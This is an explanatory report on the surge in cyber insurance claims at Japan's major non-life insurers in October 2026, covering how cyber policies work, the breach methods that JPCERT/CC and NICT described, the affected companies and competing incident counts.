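# The surge in cyber insurance claims in Japan in autumn 2026 and the part played by AI-driven attacks

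## What Japan's insurers reported, and how cyber insurance works

On 19 November 2026 Japan's largest property insurers reported a sharp rise in claims on cyber insurance, which pays a company's costs and liabilities after a cyberattack or data leak, up to a limit. Tokio Marine Holdings received about three times its usual number of claim notifications in October. Sompo Holdings said its October claims were about two and a half times their average over the year to 30 September. Both companies gave the figures at earnings briefings, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal as *AI-fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (2026). Bloomberg linked the rise to a string of personal data leaks in Japan and to attackers' more sophisticated methods as AI advances. As reported, neither company's figure separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so other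 evidence is needed to establish the cause.

Tokio Marine, Sompo and MS&AD Insurance Group Holdings are Japan's three major non-life insurance groups. Non-life insurance covers property, vehicles, accidents and legal liability. The *Overview of Financial Results of Major Non-Life Insurance Groups* (2026), published by Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (FSA), gives their revenue for the year to March 2026. Tokio Marine had underwriting revenue of about ¥6.5 trillion and MS&AD about ¥5.8 trillion, while Sompo, which reports a slightly different measure, had insurance revenue of about ¥5.4 trillion. Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản*, a Vietnamese account of the Japanese market, cites the General Insurance Association of Japan (GIAJ), the insurers' trade body, for total cyber insurance premiums of about ¥50 billion in the same year. Even if the three groups had sold every cyber policy,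 the premiums would have been roughly 0.3% of their combined revenue.

The briefings accompanied results for April to September, so the profits that the groups announced that week do not include October's claims. According to Jiji Press's *1st-Half Profit Falls at 2 of 3 Major Japan Nonlife Insurers* (2026), net profit fell 40.7% at Sompo, to ¥213.8 billion, and 17.3% at MS&AD, to ¥363.7 billion, while Tokio Marine's rose 7.9% to ¥478.4 billion. Jiji attributes these changes to US interest rates, an earthquake in Kumamoto, heavy rain in Chiba and, at Tokio Marine, fewer large fire claims, and does not list cyberattacks as a cause.

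### What the companies counted

Several figures showing a roughly threefold increase circulated in November. Some count harm that policyholders reported, while others count interest in buying insurance.

| Company | What it counted | October level | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine | Claim notifications | 3 times | "Usual" level, period not stated |
| Tokio Marine | Requests for advice on its emergency hotline | About 3 times | Monthly average, April to September 2026 |
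| Sompo | Claims | 2.5 times | Average over the year to 30 September 2026 |
| Sompo | Enquiries about raising or widening cover | 3 times | Normal level |
| The three major insurers | Policyholders' reports of leaked information | 2.5 to 3 times | Before September 2026 |

Bloomberg's description of Sompo's claims as running "2.5 times higher" than an average is ambiguous. It could mean 2.5 times the average or, taken literally, 3.5 times. Bloomberg's text in The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* has the same wording, and the newspaper's summary, "2½ times more", is equally ambiguous. The lower figure is much more likely. Báo Mới puts the rise at the three major insurers at 2.5 to 3 times the earlier number, and a Sompo figure of 3.5 would fall outside that range. The ordinary Japanese expression, *2.5-bai*, also means multiplication by 2.5. However,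 the Báo Mới range refers to reports of leaked information, which may be a narrower category than all cyber claims.

Tokio Marine's two figures are harder to separate. Since 2022 the company has run a free, 24-hour hotline where specialists advise insured companies that suspect an attack. A call need not lead to a notification, which is a policyholder's report to its insurer that an incident may lead to a claim. The caller may find that nothing happened, or that the damage is too small to pursue. A company can also notify its insurer without calling the hotline. Báo Mới reports the rise in hotline requests separately from the rise in policyholders' reports, which suggests two counts. But because the two increases are the same size and Bloomberg's account does not define "usual", it remains possible that both come from one log of contacts. In either case, the figures are not independent evidence,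 because a single breach can easily produce both a call and a notification.

MS&AD does not seem to have given its own figure. At the company's briefing, senior executive officer Yasuko Fukuda said of sales that there was "significant room for the market to expand". If the three major insurers in the Vietnamese report are the usual three, MS&AD's increase was about the same size as its rivals', but this is inferred from a range and was not disclosed by the company.

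The baselines also limit what the ratios can show. Sompo's is a twelve-month average, which smooths out odd months but hides any trend within the year. If monthly claims had climbed steadily from 80 to 120 over the twelve months, averaging 100, an October total of 250 would be 2.5 times the average but only about 2.1 times the September number. Tokio Marine's "usual" level could refer to last October, to the past six months or to something looser. Its ratio of three, against Sompo's two and a half, therefore doesn't show that its customers fared worse. The published accounts also don't give the number of claims behind either ratio.

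Even so, the jump is much larger than ordinary growth. US insurers, in a much larger market, reported more than 56,000 cyber claims in 2025, an increase that Claims Journal puts at 20% over the previous year. The Japanese companies reported an increase of 150% to 200% in a single month. Their figures are a poor guide to the total number of attacks in the country because they cover only insured companies, and just 8.8% of small and medium-sized businesses in a GIAJ survey had cyber insurance.

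Sompo's enquiries reflect demand for insurance. Junsuke Koike, an executive vice president, said that enquiries about higher coverage amounts or additional items had tripled from normal levels. The Chinese technology site IT之家, summarising a report by the Japanese outlet ITmedia, said that enquiries at Sompo Japan, the group's main Japanese insurer, had been at three times the previous month's number since October. Callers asked how soon a policy could start and what help they would get after an incident. They were worried about a loss, but most had presumably not had one.

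### What a cyber policy covers

Companies normally pay for cyber insurance through an annual premium, which insurers set mainly by the customer's line of business and annual revenue. For example, according to Báo Mới, a company with revenue of ¥1 billion (about $6.3 million) would pay several hundred thousand yen a year for cover against both its own business losses and claims by others. The average premium is lower, at about ¥145,000 per contract, based on ¥50 billion of premiums and the roughly 345,000 cyber contracts GIAJ counted in the year to March 2026. Many of the contracts must therefore be for quite small companies or fairly narrow cover.

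*Cyber insurance unpacked* (2026), by Currat, Perry and Yong of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, explains that insurers sell cyber cover either as a standalone policy or as an addition to another product. In Japan, insurers have proposed that small companies buy it as an option on a general business policy. Both forms are difficult to price because insurers have only a short record of cyber losses, the methods of attack keep changing, and many customers depend on the same software, so one attack can affect many of them at once. Fire cover is easier to price because insurers have decades of data, and a warehouse fire in Osaka does not make one in Sapporo more likely.

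Cyber insurance can cover the policyholder's own losses (first-party cover) and its liability to other people (third-party cover). If an intruder copies a retailer's customer database, the retailer's own losses include the cost of investigating how the intruder got in, repairing systems, restoring data and opening a call centre for anxious customers. They also include lost sales if it closes its online shop in the meantime. If customers then demand compensation for the exposure of their personal details, that is a liability. Japanese policies commonly cover both. Horiguchi (堀口), in *復旧費用1000万円超が6割 被害相次ぐサイバー攻撃、保険広がるも中小企業に死角*, lists investigation, the recovery of systems and data, and call centres among the costs that insurers reimburse, though the exact scope depends on the company and the plan. Báo Mới adds compensation to people whose information leaked and losses while the business is shut.

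After an incident, the retailer's investigators send their invoice within weeks, whether or not any customer complains. Liability costs depend on how many people seek compensation and what they can prove, and they can take far longer to settle. Many policies also provide services, including forensic investigators, lawyers and advisers on public communication. These may be more useful than the money to a small company with no security staff. Daisuke Kyogaku, a senior manager in Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire's cyber division, said that small companies often do not know what to do in an attack, and that many ask about insurance hoping to get access to an advisory service.

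Ransom payments are the best-known exclusion. In a ransomware attack, the intruder disables a company's systems and demands money to restore them. Horiguchi reports that Japanese insurers will not reimburse that money under any plan because doing so might encourage the crime. International practice is looser, and Currat and colleagues list cyber extortion among the risks that first-party cover typically includes. The Japanese exclusion applies only to the ransom, so a company that refuses to pay and rebuilds its systems can still claim recovery costs, subject to the policy's terms.

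Some other gaps in coverage are less clear. Currat and colleagues describe exclusions for state-sponsored attacks, for terrorism and for failures that affect a whole system of companies at once, and they note that courts in some jurisdictions have yet to test the wording. It can be hard to establish who carried out an intrusion, let alone whether a government was behind it. Coverage is also uncertain under older property and liability policies that neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude cyber losses, a problem the industry calls "silent cyber". A company without a cyber policy may try to claim under its property insurance, and such a claim might never be counted as a cyber claim.

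Insurers write such exclusions partly because they fear accumulation, in which a single cause leads to losses on many policies at once. Examples include a flaw in widely used software or an outage at a large cloud provider. One would expect a simultaneous jump at several insurers if October's intrusions had a common cause, but also if many unconnected attackers had been active in the same month, and the two cannot be distinguished from the insurers' ratios.

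### How much a policy can pay

Every policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay under it. In November, Bloomberg reported that standard total limits in Japan and overseas range from about ¥100 million (roughly $630,000) to several hundred million yen per contract, while IT之家 reported that many companies choose limits of ¥500 million to ¥1 billion.

The ranges overlap at several hundred million yen and probably describe different groups of customers. Bloomberg presents its range as standard in a passage on Tokio Marine's underwriting. The higher range comes from a report that draws on Sompo Japan and describes what "many" buyers choose. Larger companies hold more personal data and have more sales to lose, so they would naturally choose higher limits. The low average premium also suggests that the groups differ, because a contract that costs ¥145,000 a year is unlikely to have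 a limit of ¥1 billion. Ordinary contracts therefore seem to start at about ¥100 million, while limits of up to ¥1 billion seem common among bigger buyers. Neither source gives a distribution, so the typical limit is a matter of judgement.

The limit caps the insurer's loss from any one customer, and the customer bears any loss above it. Currat and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of $4.44 million for the global average cost of a data breach, or about ¥700 million at the November exchange rate. A company with a limit of ¥100 million would have to cover most of that itself, though a small Japanese business would usually have a much smaller breach than the large organisations that raise the global average.

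Insurers can also change limits when claims rise. Yoshinari Endo, a managing executive officer at Tokio Marine, said his company might cap payouts or tighten terms according to a customer's risk. Sompo had already taken a different approach in October, when it announced a service that would scan policyholders' internet-facing systems for weaknesses from 1 December (FinWave Japan, *損保ジャパンなど3社、サイバー保険契約者へASM提供を12月1日から開始*, 2026).

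### From notifications to money

The November figures count files opened, and a notification costs the insurer very little by itself. The policyholder reports an incident, often before anyone knows what the intruder took, and the insurer opens a file. Investigators then establish what happened, the company adds up its costs, and the insurer checks them against the policy. Some files close without a payout because the loss turns out to be trivial or an exclusion applies, while other claims grow for a year or more. An unnamed insurance executive cited by Báo Mới did not expect the losses from October onwards to be clear before January 2027.

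Insurers split the cost of claims into frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost of a claim. The October disclosures cover only frequency, and they measure it imperfectly because an insurer that sells more policies will receive more claims even if each customer's risk stays the same. Nearly all of the rise, however, was in claims per policy. The three major insurers had 5.4% more cyber contracts in April to September 2026 than a year earlier. Adjusting for that growth reduces Sompo's 2.5-fold increase to about 2.4-fold and Tokio Marine's threefold increase to about 2.8-fold.

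There is no information yet on the severity of the claims. A wave of intrusions into small websites might have produced many cheap claims, or a few leaks of millions of customer records could cost more than all the other claims combined.

The loss ratio combines these elements with price. It is the cost of claims divided by the premiums earned over the same period. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 cyber policies at ¥200,000 each, which bring in ¥200 million a year, and normally gets one claim a month at an average cost of ¥8 million. Its twelve claims a year cost ¥96 million, so its loss ratio is 48%. The rest of the premium pays for staff, commissions and reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves), and anything left over is profit.

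| Invented case | Claims in the year | Cost of claims | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 12 | ¥96 million | 48% |
| Claims triple in October only | 14 | ¥112 million | 56% |
| Claims triple from October to March | 24 | ¥192 million | 96% |
| The same, but each extra claim costs half as much | 24 | ¥144 million | 72% |

One bad month has little effect on the insurer's result for the year, but six use up almost all the premium before staff costs, unless the additional claims are small. Tokio Marine said in November that it expected losses to stay within its annual plan, which fits easily with the second row of the table but is harder to reconcile with the third.

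New customers do not bring the ratio down straight away, because an insurer counts a premium as earned gradually over the life of the policy. If a company frightened by the news buys a one-year policy at the start of November, the insurer will have earned five twelfths of the premium by the end of March, but the company can make a claim in the first week.

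## How the attacks on Japanese companies worked

Many of the Japanese companies that disclosed breaches in autumn 2026 had customer data stolen from an online service. Intruders got into an internet-connected server and copied names, email addresses and sometimes identity documents. On 8 October JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer security incidents in Japan, warned that thefts of this kind, which it treated separately from everyday ransomware, might be increasing. According to @IT's *「一般公開していないから安全」は通用しない JPCERT/CCが示した不正アクセス4つの手口* (2026), the centre described its information as limited and fragmentary because organisations had shared few technical details. It had not confirmed that all the incidents involved the same method.

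The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that advises companies on security, was equally cautious the next day. It could not attribute the breaches to a flaw in any particular product, and it thought attackers had probably got in through internet-facing applications and user accounts, according to @IT's *不正アクセス被害激増、今、何をすべきか？* (2026). A single software flaw is therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump in insurance claims, although breaches at a few suppliers did affect many of their customers at once.

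### The four cases in JPCERT/CC's warning

JPCERT/CC sorted the attack methods into four cases. Mynavi News' *国内で不正アクセス相次ぐ、JPCERT/CCが注意喚起* (2026) describes the three in its original warning, and JPCERT/CC added the fourth on 9 October.

Case A is a search for known vulnerabilities. These have been published, usually together with an update that removes them, so the attacks work on companies that have not installed the update. The attackers did not seem to rely on a single vulnerability and may have looked for different ones depending on the software each target ran. JPCERT/CC also thought they might be exploiting careless administration, for example by downloading configuration files or backups that a company had left accessible. Configuration files often contain database passwords, and backups may contain customer records.

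Later evidence from the government's National Cybersecurity Office fits this case well. On 5 November the office said it had seen several breaches that apparently resulted from basic lapses by companies or their contractors, as @IT's *「対策済み」と言い切るには早い 徹底しないとマズい“不正アクセス対策8選* (2026) reported. Some had configured their websites badly, and others were still running software its maker no longer supported. In some incidents the intruders may have combined weaknesses that security tests had rated as fairly minor. For example, a test that scores each weakness separately might give low scores to a forgotten test page that reveals staff usernames and a login page that allows unlimited guesses, and miss that together they could let an intruder in.

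Case B is the misuse of APIs. An API is the interface through which a program exchanges data with a server. A shopping app, for instance, uses one to fetch a customer's orders, and the same server may have other functions that only staff should use. Attackers reverse-engineered published smartphone apps, found internal functions not available on the apps' normal screens, and sent requests to them directly. They changed users' permissions and created accounts without authorisation. Some used API keys (in effect, passwords for programs) stolen from other systems, so a breach at one company could help attackers get into another.

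Case C concerns Metabase, an analytics tool that small and medium-sized companies connect to their databases. On 6 August its developer disclosed that someone had already attacked its cloud service through a previously unknown flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Metabase zero-day exploited to access Framework customer data* (2026). The flaw allowed SQL injection, in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. An attacker could become a Metabase administrator without logging in, take the stored passwords for the connected databases, and read their contents, even if the company had carefully secured the databases themselves.

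Early victims abroad included Framework, an American laptop maker, and Tally, a Belgian company that provides online forms. JPCERT/CC issued a separate alert about Metabase on 14 August. The suspicious traffic it listed in October dated from early August to early September, so some attackers were still trying to exploit the flaw weeks after the fix came out. Companies that ran their own copy of Metabase had to install the fix themselves. They also had to replace the stored passwords, because attackers who had already copied them could still use them after the update.

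Case D, which JPCERT/CC added on 9 October, involves a web shell, a program planted on a server to take commands. The commands arrive as web requests, like those from a visitor's browser. In the reported incident, the shell was on an application server reachable through a public web server, and an outside computer contacted it repeatedly in September. A web shell keeps a way in open, so the intruder must first have entered by another route, possibly an old vulnerability as in Case A. Repairing that vulnerability does not remove the shell, so a company that has updated all its software may still have an intruder inside. It needs to check the servers behind its website as well as the website itself.

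Data also leaked from systems that customers never use, such as analytics tools and staff management systems. Their owners may have thought these systems were safe because they had never advertised them to the public.

### The app-to-backend attack

On 13 October the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) gave a fuller account of attacks that resemble Case B. Its threat analysis team called the method an app-to-backend (A2B) attack. The backend is the server or servers that handle logins and store customers' data. The attacker studies a published app to learn how its backend works, then attacks the backend.

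In the attacks that NICT identified, the attackers downloaded Android apps from the Japanese section of Google Play and analysed their code. According to Mynavi News' *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、Androidアプリからサーバを狙う攻撃にNICTが警鐘* (2026), they could learn from the code which servers the app contacts, how the API is organised, what a request has to contain and what the replies look like. They then wrote requests to suit each server. This takes more work than sending one standard attack to thousands of servers, but attackers can use it to find faults that exist in only one company's system.

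According to ASCII.jp's *相次ぐ情報漏えい、スマホアプリが攻撃の入口に？*, data can leak even when nobody has infected the customer's phone or taken over the app. The app may have no vulnerability. Keeping a phone up to date and choosing good passwords does not protect customers from this kind of theft, because the server gives their data to someone else.

NICT found attackers looking mainly for four kinds of flaw in the servers. SQL injection, the problem in Metabase, can expose or alter the contents of a database. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on the server. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make the server contact other systems, including internal ones closed to outsiders. An insecure direct object reference, or IDOR, means the server returns a record to anyone who supplies its number, without properly checking that the person may see it.

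#### Why hiding the API does not help

Anybody can find an API's address by downloading an app that uses it, because the app needs the address to contact the server. Some developers wrongly assume that an API is safe because nobody outside the company knows its address. @IT's *フロント側の“隠す”努力はもう徒労 AI時代の「A2B攻撃」が突く、APIと認可の落とし穴* explains that Android apps usually keep the names of their components, and any text written into the code, including secret keys, in a form that anyone who installs the app can read fairly easily.

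Developers can scramble the code to make it harder to follow. This only delays a patient analyst, who can still work out what the code does because the phone must be able to run it. AI may shorten the delay, since it can keep working where a person would give up. An analyst can also find the address without reading the code, for example from the app's network traffic.

Requiring customers to log in does not solve the problem either. NICT found that the attackers also targeted functions available only after login. Many shops and membership schemes let anyone open an account, so an attacker can register and reach those functions.

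#### An order-lookup service

HeadTopics' *アプリを解析して裏側のサーバーを攻撃!?* (2026) illustrates the danger with an order-lookup service. Suppose a shop's app lets customers see their past orders. Ms Sato logs in and taps on order 1047. The app sends the server the order number and proof of her login, and the server returns the items ordered, her name and her delivery address.

The server has checked that Ms Sato is a customer, but not that order 1047 is hers. If a request for order 1048 carries the same proof of login, the server will return a stranger's name and address. In security terms, the server authenticates her (establishes who she is) but fails to authorise the request (check whether she is allowed to have the data).

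Ms Sato would never notice the fault, because the app shows her only her own orders. A tester who used only the app's screens would miss it too. Redesigning the app would not fix the fault, because an attacker can send requests to the server without the app. The shop has to change the server so that it checks whether the account requesting an order is the one that placed it, and refuses the request if it is not.

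@IT's *情報漏えいを招く新手口「A2B攻撃」とは？* (2026) notes that an IDOR can expose a great deal of data if attackers can guess or list the identifiers. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, an attacker sending one request a second would collect 86,400 of them in a day. JPCERT/CC recommends limiting how many requests a server accepts in a given period, which would slow the theft and make it easier to spot. Random order numbers would also help. The shop would still need to add the missing check, because without it anyone who obtained a valid number could see the order.

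NICT described A2B attacks as one cause of the breaches in Japan but did not estimate what share they caused. Findings from JPCERT/CC give this account some independent support. On 15 October, JPCERT/CC said it had found Android app files on a server used in attacks, and that attackers had used AI to scan for known flaws and to attack APIs (Mynavi News, *攻撃者はAIでアプリを解析していた*, 2026).

### What the victims lost

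The companies' own explanations are usually short, and some are too vague to match to one of JPCERT/CC's cases.

| Company | Data affected | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Ymirlink (email delivery) | At least 51.6 million records | Flaw in a program, then stolen staff credentials |
| Times Car (car sharing) | About 6.62 million accounts | Vulnerability in its web system |
| JR East (railway) | Possibly about 6.09 million accounts | Ransomware at its supplier IDC Frontier |
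| MrMax (retail) | Up to 1.74 million members' details | Misuse of a software function |
| Rakuten Drive (online storage) | Files from 15,382 accounts | Stolen administrator credentials |

Times Car detected the intrusion on the morning of 25 September and shut the attacker out by the following morning, while the car-sharing service kept running. @IT's *タイムズカーで不正アクセス 「退会済み」含む約660万件の情報が流出* (2026) reports that the victims included former members and people who had never finished signing up. No credit card data leaked, but the system held images of driving licences and other identity documents. Investigators found signs that the attacker had sent out 1,464,800 of these images and opened another 891,602 without sending them out.

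The images were encrypted, so whoever has them may not be able to view them. Even so, the parent company, Park24, offered ¥3,000 to each user whose images had apparently left the system. Jiji Press' *免許証画像漏えい、見舞金３０００円＝「タイムズカー」、被害会員は集団訴訟へ* (2026) puts the total at about ¥4.4 billion, part of a special loss of ¥5.5 billion that also includes the cost of responding to the breach. Times Car had been keeping the images for seven years after a member left. ASCII.jp's *タイムズカー、免許証画像流出で3000円相当のお見舞金 146万人対象* reported that it now plans to delete them once registration is complete. Deleting the images earlier would have left far fewer for the attacker to take, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

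Ymirlink, which sends email on behalf of other businesses, gave the most detailed explanation. Mynavi News' *ユミルリンクの不正アクセス、JR・りそな銀行・サイボウズなどに影響 被害企業一覧* (2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in one of Ymirlink's programs to steal the credentials of support and quality-control staff, planted a malicious program and exported data from the databases. There were also signs that the attacker had tried the stolen credentials on other systems. The intrusion combined elements of Case A and Case D.

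Ymirlink's first estimate, on 19 October, was about 9 million records from five systems. A week later the total was 51,628,280 records from 49 systems, and the company was still counting at 16 systems. One person could appear on many mailing lists, so the number of people affected must be lower. Each of the 49 systems served a single corporate customer. By 28 October Resona Bank, Nomura Securities, the software company Cybozu and three railway companies were among those that had announced actual or possible leaks. One customer, a training company, heard on 20 October that no leak of its data had been confirmed, and on 26 October that its data had leaked.

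A break-in at a supplier can therefore lead to many insurance notifications, if the supplier's customers have their own policies. Suppliers other than Ymirlink were also involved. The watchmaker Citizen, for example, announced a possible leak after a breach at Scala Communications, which ran Citizen's enquiry forms. On 9 October Daiichikosho, which operates the Big Echo karaoke chain, said an intrusion into a contractor's system might have compromised the details of about 8.72 million customers.

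Rakuten Drive lost data from far fewer accounts, but the data was more personal. Someone obtained an administrator's credentials and used them to view or take customers' stored photographs and documents. According to Mynavi News' *【一覧】MrMaxで最大173万人、旭化成で約51万人……10月6日も相次いだ不正アクセス* (2026), this went on from 29 January to 17 September, and the company announced it on 6 October. Fixing a software flaw would not have stopped an intruder who already had a valid login. MrMax, which made its announcement the same day, said an intruder had misused a function of the software behind its app and online store. That would fit an A2B attack, but also several other methods.

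Attackers were exploiting Metabase in August, and NICT advised companies to start by checking their logs from August onwards. October's notifications to insurers therefore probably include intrusions from earlier months that companies found only when they looked for them. Attacks in October may have risen by less than claims did.

#### Ransomware at IDC Frontier

The railway company JR East said that a ransomware attack on IDC Frontier, a cloud services subsidiary of SoftBank, might have compromised about 6.09 million customer accounts, according to Jiji Press' *More Japanese Firms Hit by Large-Scale Data Breaches*. It was less certain that data had been copied than at Times Car, where investigators found signs that data had been transferred out.

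A ransomware attack stops the victim's systems from working, so the victim notices at once and its costs start immediately. A data thief has good reason to stay quiet, and the victim may keep trading for months, as Rakuten Drive did. The two can overlap, because IPA warned that thieves may threaten to publish what they have stolen, so a company can face extortion even while its systems still work. Counting every leak as a ransomware attack, or the reverse, would misstate both the method and the likely cost.

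### The flaw in PHP

In late October news organisations reported that AI had exposed a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. UDN's *AI揪網站系統PHP大漏洞 恐遭駭客利用*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that a researcher at the American security company Calif was auditing PHP's source code in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other researchers had suspected a problem in the affected part of the code decades earlier, but people gradually forgot about it. With the model's help, the Calif researcher found a way to exploit the flaw.

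The Hacker News credits researchers at Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with finding and reporting two flaws, together called PHP2Shell. Both have a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The flaws are in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes. In the order-lookup example, by contrast, the fault is in the shop's own code, and no update from a software supplier will repair it.

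PHP's developers published the flaws on 21 October, a day after details had leaked. That evening Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi urged website owners to install the fix as soon as possible, or to consider taking their sites offline if they could not. On 22 October, only a day after the flaws were published, the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that the government had received no reports of damage, according to Jiji Press' *ＰＨＰ対応、異例の呼び掛け＝政府、経済・社会の打撃懸念*. But The News International's *Japan plans cyberattack simulation as PHP vulnerabilities raise security concerns* reported millions of hacking attempts worldwide that week.

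Nothing published so far connects PHP2Shell with the breaches at Times Car, Ymirlink or the other companies above, all of which had come to light before the details leaked. An attacker could have found the flaws independently and used them in secret, but there is no evidence of that. The disclosure shows that AI can help find a serious vulnerability in widely used software, but not that criminals used AI to break into any particular company.

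The PHP flaw may still have affected the insurers' October figures. JR East, Nomura and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group were among the companies that suspended some services while they dealt with it. Some of the extra calls to Tokio Marine's hotline in the last ten days of the month could have come from companies that were worried about the flaw but had not lost any data.

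## How many incidents there were

The main counts of cyber incidents in Japan all rose sharply in 2026, but by very different amounts. Reports to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), the regulator to which companies must report data leaks, rose most steeply. The PPC received 2,094 reports of leaks through unauthorised access from 1 April to 16 October, compared with 1,256 in all of fiscal 2025, according to the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble*. Jiji Press's *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives monthly figures of fewer than 200 until June, 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, followed by 830 in the first 16 days of October.

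These numbers are preliminary, and they understate the total because they leave out financial and telecommunications companies, several of which disclosed large breaches that autumn. The PPC does not seem to have published a figure for late October or November.

The PPC's total for all leak reports is much larger and is a poor measure of attacks. The PPC received 19,417 reports in fiscal 2025, and the minister then responsible said that many involved hospitals and pharmacies giving documents to the wrong people (Jiji Press, *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*). It received another 6,101 from April to June 2026 (MLex, *Japan sees rise in data-breach notifications in April-June, PPC says*, 2026). The PPC's monthly figures suggest that only about 8% of these involved unauthorised access.

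Private companies compile their own counts. The security company Trend Micro found 233 incidents in October, more than double the previous monthly record, set in September 2024, according to a Nikkei report carried by CNA. MM Research Institute, a Tokyo market research firm, counted 193, up 138% on September, according to a Financial Times article summarised by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. ITPro's *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (2026) reported that Macnica, a Japanese IT company, counted 119 attacks from January to 6 October.

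| Who counts | What counts as one incident | October 2026 | Earlier period | Monthly average in that period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPC | A confirmed or suspected leak through unauthorised access that a company reports | 830 by 16 October (about 1,600 a month at that pace) | 1,256 in fiscal 2025 | 105 | About 15 times |
| Trend Micro | A confirmed attack that an organisation discloses | 233 | 607 in January–September 2026 | 67 | 3.5 times |
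| MM Research Institute | A confirmed or possible leak made public by the victim or the press | 193 | 454 in January–September 2026 | 50 | 3.8 times |
| Macnica | Not stated | No monthly figure (119 from January to 6 October) | 86 in 2025 | 7 | Not comparable |

Trend Micro's *2025年の国内セキュリティインシデントを振り返る* (2025), a review of the previous year, defines what the company counts as an incident, and the same rules presumably still apply. The count excludes cases known only from press reports, and follow-up announcements about the same attack do not add to it. A client of a breached supplier counts as a separate case if it makes its own announcement, as happened in 105 of the 559 incidents in 2025. Trend Micro has since raised the 2025 total to 594, which UDN cites alongside the 607 for January to September 2026, so the October figure may also rise as more cases come to light.

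According to Nippon.com, MM Research Institute removes duplicates by matching the names of organisations and services, and assigns each case to the month it was first reported. In its figures for leaks through outside services, it counts all leaks from one service as a single case. Its total is probably the closest of the four to the number of separate break-ins, though it omits those that haven't been made public.

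Macnica's total is so low that it must cover only a selection of attacks, perhaps the more serious ones, but it still helps to date the increase. About 81 of the 119 attacks had occurred since July, or roughly 25 a month, compared with six a month in the first half of the year. The PPC's reports also began to climb in July, so the increase was under way well before the insurers' October surge.

### Incidents compared with claims

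The fifteenfold increase in the table is projected from the first 16 days of October, when the PPC received 830 reports, or about 52 a day. At that rate, the total for the month would be about 1,600, which is 15 times the fiscal 2025 average of 105 a month. The 830 reports alone are about eight times that average.

Different baselines explain part of the gap between this ratio and the insurers' increase of two and a half to three times. The headline ratio uses fiscal 2025 as its baseline, which is low because reports had already doubled by the summer. Tokio Marine compared its hotline requests with the average for April to September 2026. Against the same six months, the PPC's October pace is about 7.6 times the average, half the headline ratio but still far above Tokio Marine's threefold rise.

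Counts of public disclosures are closer to the insurers' experience. Trend Micro's October figure is about 3.5 times its monthly average for the first nine months of the year. MM Research Institute's figure can be compared with the same baseline as Sompo's, the year to 30 September. *Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026) gives 432 leaks for all of 2025 and 304 for its first nine months, which leaves 128 for October to December. Adding the 454 from January to September 2026 makes 582, or 48.5 a month. October's 193 leaks were therefore about four times the monthly average, while Sompo's claims were two and a half times their average.

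Claims and disclosed incidents rose by broadly similar amounts, though claims rose somewhat less. The increase in claims is therefore unlikely to come only from nervous customers reporting trivial events. The similarity does not prove that the same incidents account for both increases, because nobody has published data matching insurance notifications to disclosed breaches.

Check Point, an Israeli security company, found that organisations in Japan each faced an average of 2,000 attempted attacks a week in October, 82% more than a year earlier but fewer than September's 2,319, according to Head Topics' *日本のサイバー攻撃増加率、世界平均を大幅に上回る82%、AI活用背景に*. Cyber Security Cloud, which protects companies' websites, detected about 475 million hostile connections in October, a record but only about 5% more than in September, according to VietnamPlus' *Số vụ tấn công mạng ở Nhật Bản cao kỷ lục* (2026). Most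 of these connections were scans, in which a program looks for weaknesses in a website and usually goes no further.

Disclosed leaks more than doubled between September and October even though the number of attempts barely changed. Either a larger share of the attempts succeeded, or companies found and announced more of the intrusions that had already happened, or both. These measures cover only the two security companies' own customers, who may be better protected than most.

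MM Research Institute counted 237 leaks in November, 23% more than in October, according to Jiji Press. If claims follow incidents even loosely, November was also a bad month for insurers.

### Why reports to the regulator rose faster

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from breaches at suppliers such as Ymirlink, because each client may then have to report the loss of its own customers' data. South Korea's privacy regulator has given the same explanation for part of the increase in the reports it receives, according to Head Topics' *AI 해킹 확산에 개인정보 유출 신고 1,019건…작년 두 배 넘어* (2026).

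The PPC has not said how many of its 830 reports had a common source, but ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026) provides a way to estimate the effect among large companies. It lists 327 disclosures by publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries from August to 13 November, and separates the breaches that spread from a supplier to its clients.

| Week | All disclosures | Spread from a supplier | Other disclosures |
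|---|---|---|---|
| 19–25 October | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 26 October–1 November | 61 | 35 | 26 |
| 2–8 November | 85 | 67 | 18 |

Over the three weeks, supplier breaches accounted for 142 of the 206 disclosures, or 69%. In the busiest week, 56 of the 85 disclosures stemmed from a breach at one email service, Arara Message. Disclosures that did not involve a supplier breach stayed at around 20 a week and were lowest in the week when the total was highest. The total rose in early November because Arara Message's clients were making their announcements, not because attacks were accelerating.

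The list ends on 13 November, the day an attack hit Karte, a customer-data service run by Plaid. Jiji Press reported that the breach exposed information held for about 2,200 client companies. It is one incident if counted by service, but could be about 2,200 if counted by client company, which is more than all the unauthorised-access reports the PPC received from April to mid-October.

The effect on insurance notifications is probably smaller. A client that has lost a few thousand email addresses may have to tell the regulator but have almost no costs to claim. It may also have no cyber policy, or expect the supplier to pay.

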